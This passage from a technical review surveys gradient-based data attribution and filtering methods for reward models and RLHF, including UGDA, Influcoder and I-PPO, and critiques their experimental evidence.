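dattri-LLM can also drop low-scoring examples during training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions while dropping half of each batch, using gradient similarity to a set of dialogue summaries. Perplexity on summaries (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) ended at 5.11 with the better of two selection rules, compared with 6.31 with all the data. They didn't compare this with dropping random examples, which might also have helped, because the model trained on everything got worse at summaries over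 time.

Quirke and colleagues describe Bergson, a library that offers a wider choice of methods. They advise using the most accurate one that the budget allows, and tested four of them by retraining GPT-2 on 400 subsets of its fine-tuning data. MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of the training run, had a linear datamodeling score of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates this from a few checkpoints, scored 0.39. EK-FAC scored 0.26, and TrackStar, which compresses its gradients, scored 0.18.

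MAGIC's near-perfect score is higher than ordinary retraining should allow. Vary and colleagues estimate that chance differences between runs would limit even a perfect method to about 0.85 on a similar GPT-2 task with one run per subset. The retrained models therefore probably saw their data in the same order as the original, and a developer who retrains in a new order should expect a lower score. MAGIC also requires control of the training run, which a team that trains its own reward model already has.

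*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to predict the cosine between two examples' gradients, so most gradients don't have to be computed. On 10,000 chats, 66 of them toxic, scoring took 126 seconds after 247 seconds of set-up, compared with 4,801 seconds for LESS. Average precision was 0.646, close to the 0.659 for LESS. The encoder performs much worse on kinds of text that weren't in its training data, and Kachler and colleagues didn't test it on preference pairs. For pairs, its input would have to include which answer was preferred.

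### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

A filter is only useful if it improves the final language model. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured both reward accuracy and the quality of the final model in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, UGDA, deals with the problem that reinforcement learning leads the language model to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

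UGDA trains several reward models and uses their average score for a first round of reinforcement learning. It then keeps the half of the resulting answers on which the reward models' scores differ most. Of these, it keeps the half whose gradients best match those of a validation set, as measured by a LESS-style score. GPT-4 rates this remaining quarter from 1 to 5, the reward models are trained on the ratings, and reinforcement learning starts again. UGDA therefore uses influence to choose the answers most worth labelling, rather than to find the most harmful labels as a noise filter does.

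The main experiment used reward models built on Gemma-2B to train Gemma-7B. The table gives pairwise accuracy on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs and the trained model's scores on three chat benchmarks. LCB and UWO lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it.

| Method | Reward accuracy | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 62.3% | 11.7 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
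| LCB | 64.8% | 12.8 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 rates a random quarter | 66.4% | 13.1 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| UWO | 66.8% | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| UGDA | 69.3% | 14.2 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

Methods with more accurate reward models generally produced better language models, but there were exceptions. LCB had a more accurate reward model than ordinary PPO but did worse on Arena-Hard. A straight line fitted to the five methods rises by about a third of a point on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard for each point of reward accuracy. If a filter's effect followed the same line, a gain of 1.5 points in accuracy would add only about half a point on either benchmark.

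This is weak evidence, because there are only five methods and they differ in more than accuracy. UGDA's accuracy may also be overstated, because Sun and colleagues took their validation examples from HH-RLHF's test sets and apparently measured accuracy on the same sets.

A cleaner reward model could also change the language model without a visible gain in accuracy. During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{ref}$, so the language model $\pi$ maximises the average of

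$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The better answer then becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. If noise has halved the margin, it becomes only 1.6 times as likely, even though the reward model still ranks the pair correctly.

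Halving every margin has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. In Wu's experiment, noise shrank the margins much faster than it lowered accuracy. A filter that restores the margins will therefore make reinforcement learning move the language model further, and a developer could get much the same effect by lowering $\beta$. A fair test should compare language models trained with and without filtering at the same distance from the starting model.

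Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure behaviour that the labels don't cover. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO. The reward model for PPO was 69% accurate. After training, the language models were on average 31% better at recognising immoral actions, but they agreed with stereotypes 150% more, leaked 12% more private information and were 25% less accurate on questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

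The reward model can't be the main cause, because DPO had similar effects without one. Most of the increase in stereotyping and the fall in truthfulness came from an earlier stage, in which the models learned to imitate the chosen answers. Better labels would not necessarily have helped, because a labeller may sincerely prefer the more agreeable answer. A developer who cares about these traits has to test the language model for them directly.

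### Tracing unwanted traits to training pairs

Li and colleagues also used influence functions to look for the pairs behind these changes. For each test prompt, they made a validation pair from the model's answers before and after a training stage, then used DataInf to find training pairs that pushed the model towards the later answer. In one pair they show, the prompt is a question about how to steal an identity, and the chosen answer suggests malware.

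The paper chose its examples because they looked harmful, then checked their scores, but didn't compare those scores with the scores of random pairs. It proposes removing harmful pairs but doesn't retrain without them. It also argues that the method is theoretically sound because the losses are convex, but they are not convex in a neural network's parameters.

The before-and-after pairs are still a convenient way to build a validation set once someone has noticed a bad habit. A developer can mark the later answer "rejected" and look for the training pairs with the lowest scores. If there is no good answer to pair with the bad one, Bergson can compute the gradient from ratings instead. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and a language model rates how strongly each shows the habit. Quirke and colleagues report that an earlier project used this method to find data that had made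 a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Removing the data reduced the misbehaviour about as much as, or more than, filtering with WildGuard, a specialised classifier for harmful text.

### Guiding labellers

Correcting a labeller's habits takes less work than repairing the labels afterwards. In Min and colleagues' simulation, as few as 50 pairs labelled by the expert, Alice, were enough to correct the weights that the labeller, Bob, gave to qualities such as verbosity. Across five versions of Bob, the cosine similarity between his weights and Alice's rose by 0.45 on average.

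Unlike Bob, real labellers would not refit their preferences to thousands of scores. After each batch, they could instead look at a few of their lowest-scoring pairs beside the expert's view of them. This would also let them say when they think the expert is wrong.

### Filtering answers during reinforcement learning

Gradient similarity can also filter the answers that a language model generates during reinforcement learning, when there may be no preference pairs. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) calls its version I-PPO. The model writes eight solutions to each of 64 problems. I-PPO computes each solution's gradient and takes its dot product with the average gradient on a set of human-preferred solutions. It discards solutions with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

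Shu and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. I-PPO was significantly better than the baselines in 36 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the share of correct solutions rose from 55.7% with ordinary PPO to 68.3%. On the smallest model, discarding a random half of the solutions did worse than I-PPO, so the benefit didn't come only from training on less data. Scoring took 0.12 seconds per solution, or about a minute for each set of 512. The whole run still took less time than ordinary PPO because I-PPO discarded more solutions as training went on.

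I-PPO had extra information from human-preferred solutions, which amounted to about 10% of the training data in some cases. Ordinary PPO apparently didn't use these solutions during reinforcement learning, so a fairer baseline would also train on them directly.

The filter also seemed to detect bad reasoning behind correct answers. GPT-4o checked the solutions that reached the right answer and found flawed, nonsensical or missing steps more often in those with negative scores. Those with positive scores tended to spell out their arithmetic step by step. The gradients may track sound reasoning, but human-preferred solutions are probably also written step by step, so some of the effect could come from matching their format.
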